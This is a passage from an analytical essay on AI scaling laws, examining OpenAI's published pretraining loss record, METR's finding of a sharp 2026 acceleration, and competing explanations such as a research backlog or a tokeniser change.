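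The size of this improvement depends on the compute budget at which someone measures it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations of this kind, whose benefit is small or even negative at low compute and grows with scale. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems that improve AI algorithms could speed up progress sharply without more hardware. If past gains came partly from growing compute, they are weaker evidence for such a speed-up. Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small, guessing that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Frequent measurements would mainly capture a new method's benefit at the budgets of the time, while a comparison made years later at a much larger budget would also include gains that only the extra compute made possible. Companies have not published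 the data needed to test this guess.

Small-scale experiments have the opposite problem, because they miss gains that appear only at large compute budgets. Patel and Han trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOPs per run. Better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years. The compute required would then have halved about every 13 months, which is near the slow end of Rahman and colleagues' interval. At 10^19 FLOPs, correcting Kaplan's allocation would save less than 10% of compute, so the gain would barely show up in experiments of this size.

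Patel and Han compared their models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because the models had trained on different datasets, which makes it unfair to compare their losses on one fixed text. This method doesn't require an irreducible loss, but benchmark scores are noisier, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones.

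### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that let outsiders apply scaling laws to its flagship models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, or loss in nats per token, of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI that was held out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by this measure and use it in shared safety standards. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

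In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by 0.022 nats a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about 7.1 times as fast. They plotted OpenAI's newest internal model but left it out of the fit. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

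The sevenfold figure uses only losses and dates. It involves no parameter counts, compute or exponents, so the dispute between 0.73 and 0.50 cannot change it. Scaling laws matter for deciding what pace to expect, and METR points out that standard ones would suggest a slowdown. The formula at the start of this section shows why. Let effective compute mean actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, and suppose it grows at a steady rate g. Then

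L − E = R·e^(−γgt), and the yearly fall in loss = γg·(L − E),

where R is the reducible loss at the start. Each year removes the same share of the reducible loss, and so fewer nats than the year before. This holds for any positive γ and any E below the measured losses. No choice of constants turns steady growth into a faster fall.

The constants do change how large the acceleration looks. Dividing each yearly fall in loss by γ·(L − E) gives the growth rate g. The table uses L = 0.91 for the slow period and L = 0.80 for the fast one, with γ = 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla surface. That value comes from web text, so the results are only illustrative for OpenAI's code. The last column shows how much more effective compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 nats. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

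| Assumed E | Yearly growth in effective compute, before 2026 | Yearly growth, 2026 | Ratio of the growth rates g | Extra effective compute to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1-fold | 3.0-fold | 8.1 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 5.8-fold | 8.7 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 19-fold | 9.7 | 5.8-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 80-fold | 11.0 | 25-fold |

The exponent γ cancels out of the ratio as long as it is the same in both periods. E does not cancel, but every possible value makes the ratio larger than 7.1, because the later models are closer to the floor, so uncertainty about E cannot remove the acceleration. That uncertainty has a far larger effect on the last column, where the answer ranges from less than a doubling to 25-fold. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that OpenAI's post lists the unknown floor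 among the difficulties of using perplexity to set limits on AI development.

### Stalled years or a new pace

The slow period is as hard to explain as the fast one, because no single pair of values for γ and E makes both look like ordinary growth. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 8 months, that alone would make effective compute grow 2.8-fold a year. With γ at 0.178, loss could fall by as little as 0.022 nats a year under such growth only if E were about 0.79, but OpenAI has since reached a loss of 0.76, which is below that value. A γ of about 0.05 with E at 0.5 would fit the slow years, but it would imply that effective compute grew more than 20,000-fold a year in 2026.

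One explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining stalled and then caught up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the break coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before that, and considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one.

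The overall numbers are compatible with the idea that the steep line since February 2026 includes a backlog that OpenAI can release only once. In the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, effective compute grew on average about 2.4-fold a year if E is 0.5, slightly less than the 2.8-fold expected from algorithms alone. If E is 0.6, the average is 3.5-fold. If the line does include a backlog, extending it would predict too much progress, but the average cannot rule out a real increase in pace at the end. Compute figures for each model would help separate the two explanations, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis.

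A measurement problem may also have made early progress look slower than it was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that the figures may not correct for the new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, an equally good model's loss per token would be about 0.045 nats higher, enough to hide two years of progress at the slow rate. The tokeniser change would not explain a break in 2026, though OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Anthropic's own record, which Kaplan released on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), offers a partial check. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and the two companies used different test data.

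A forecast of loss covers only the base model. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. In 2026 there was a break in OpenAI's loss, but Techkoll reports no matching break in two broad capability indices, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as long chains of reasoning, which pretraining loss does not measure.
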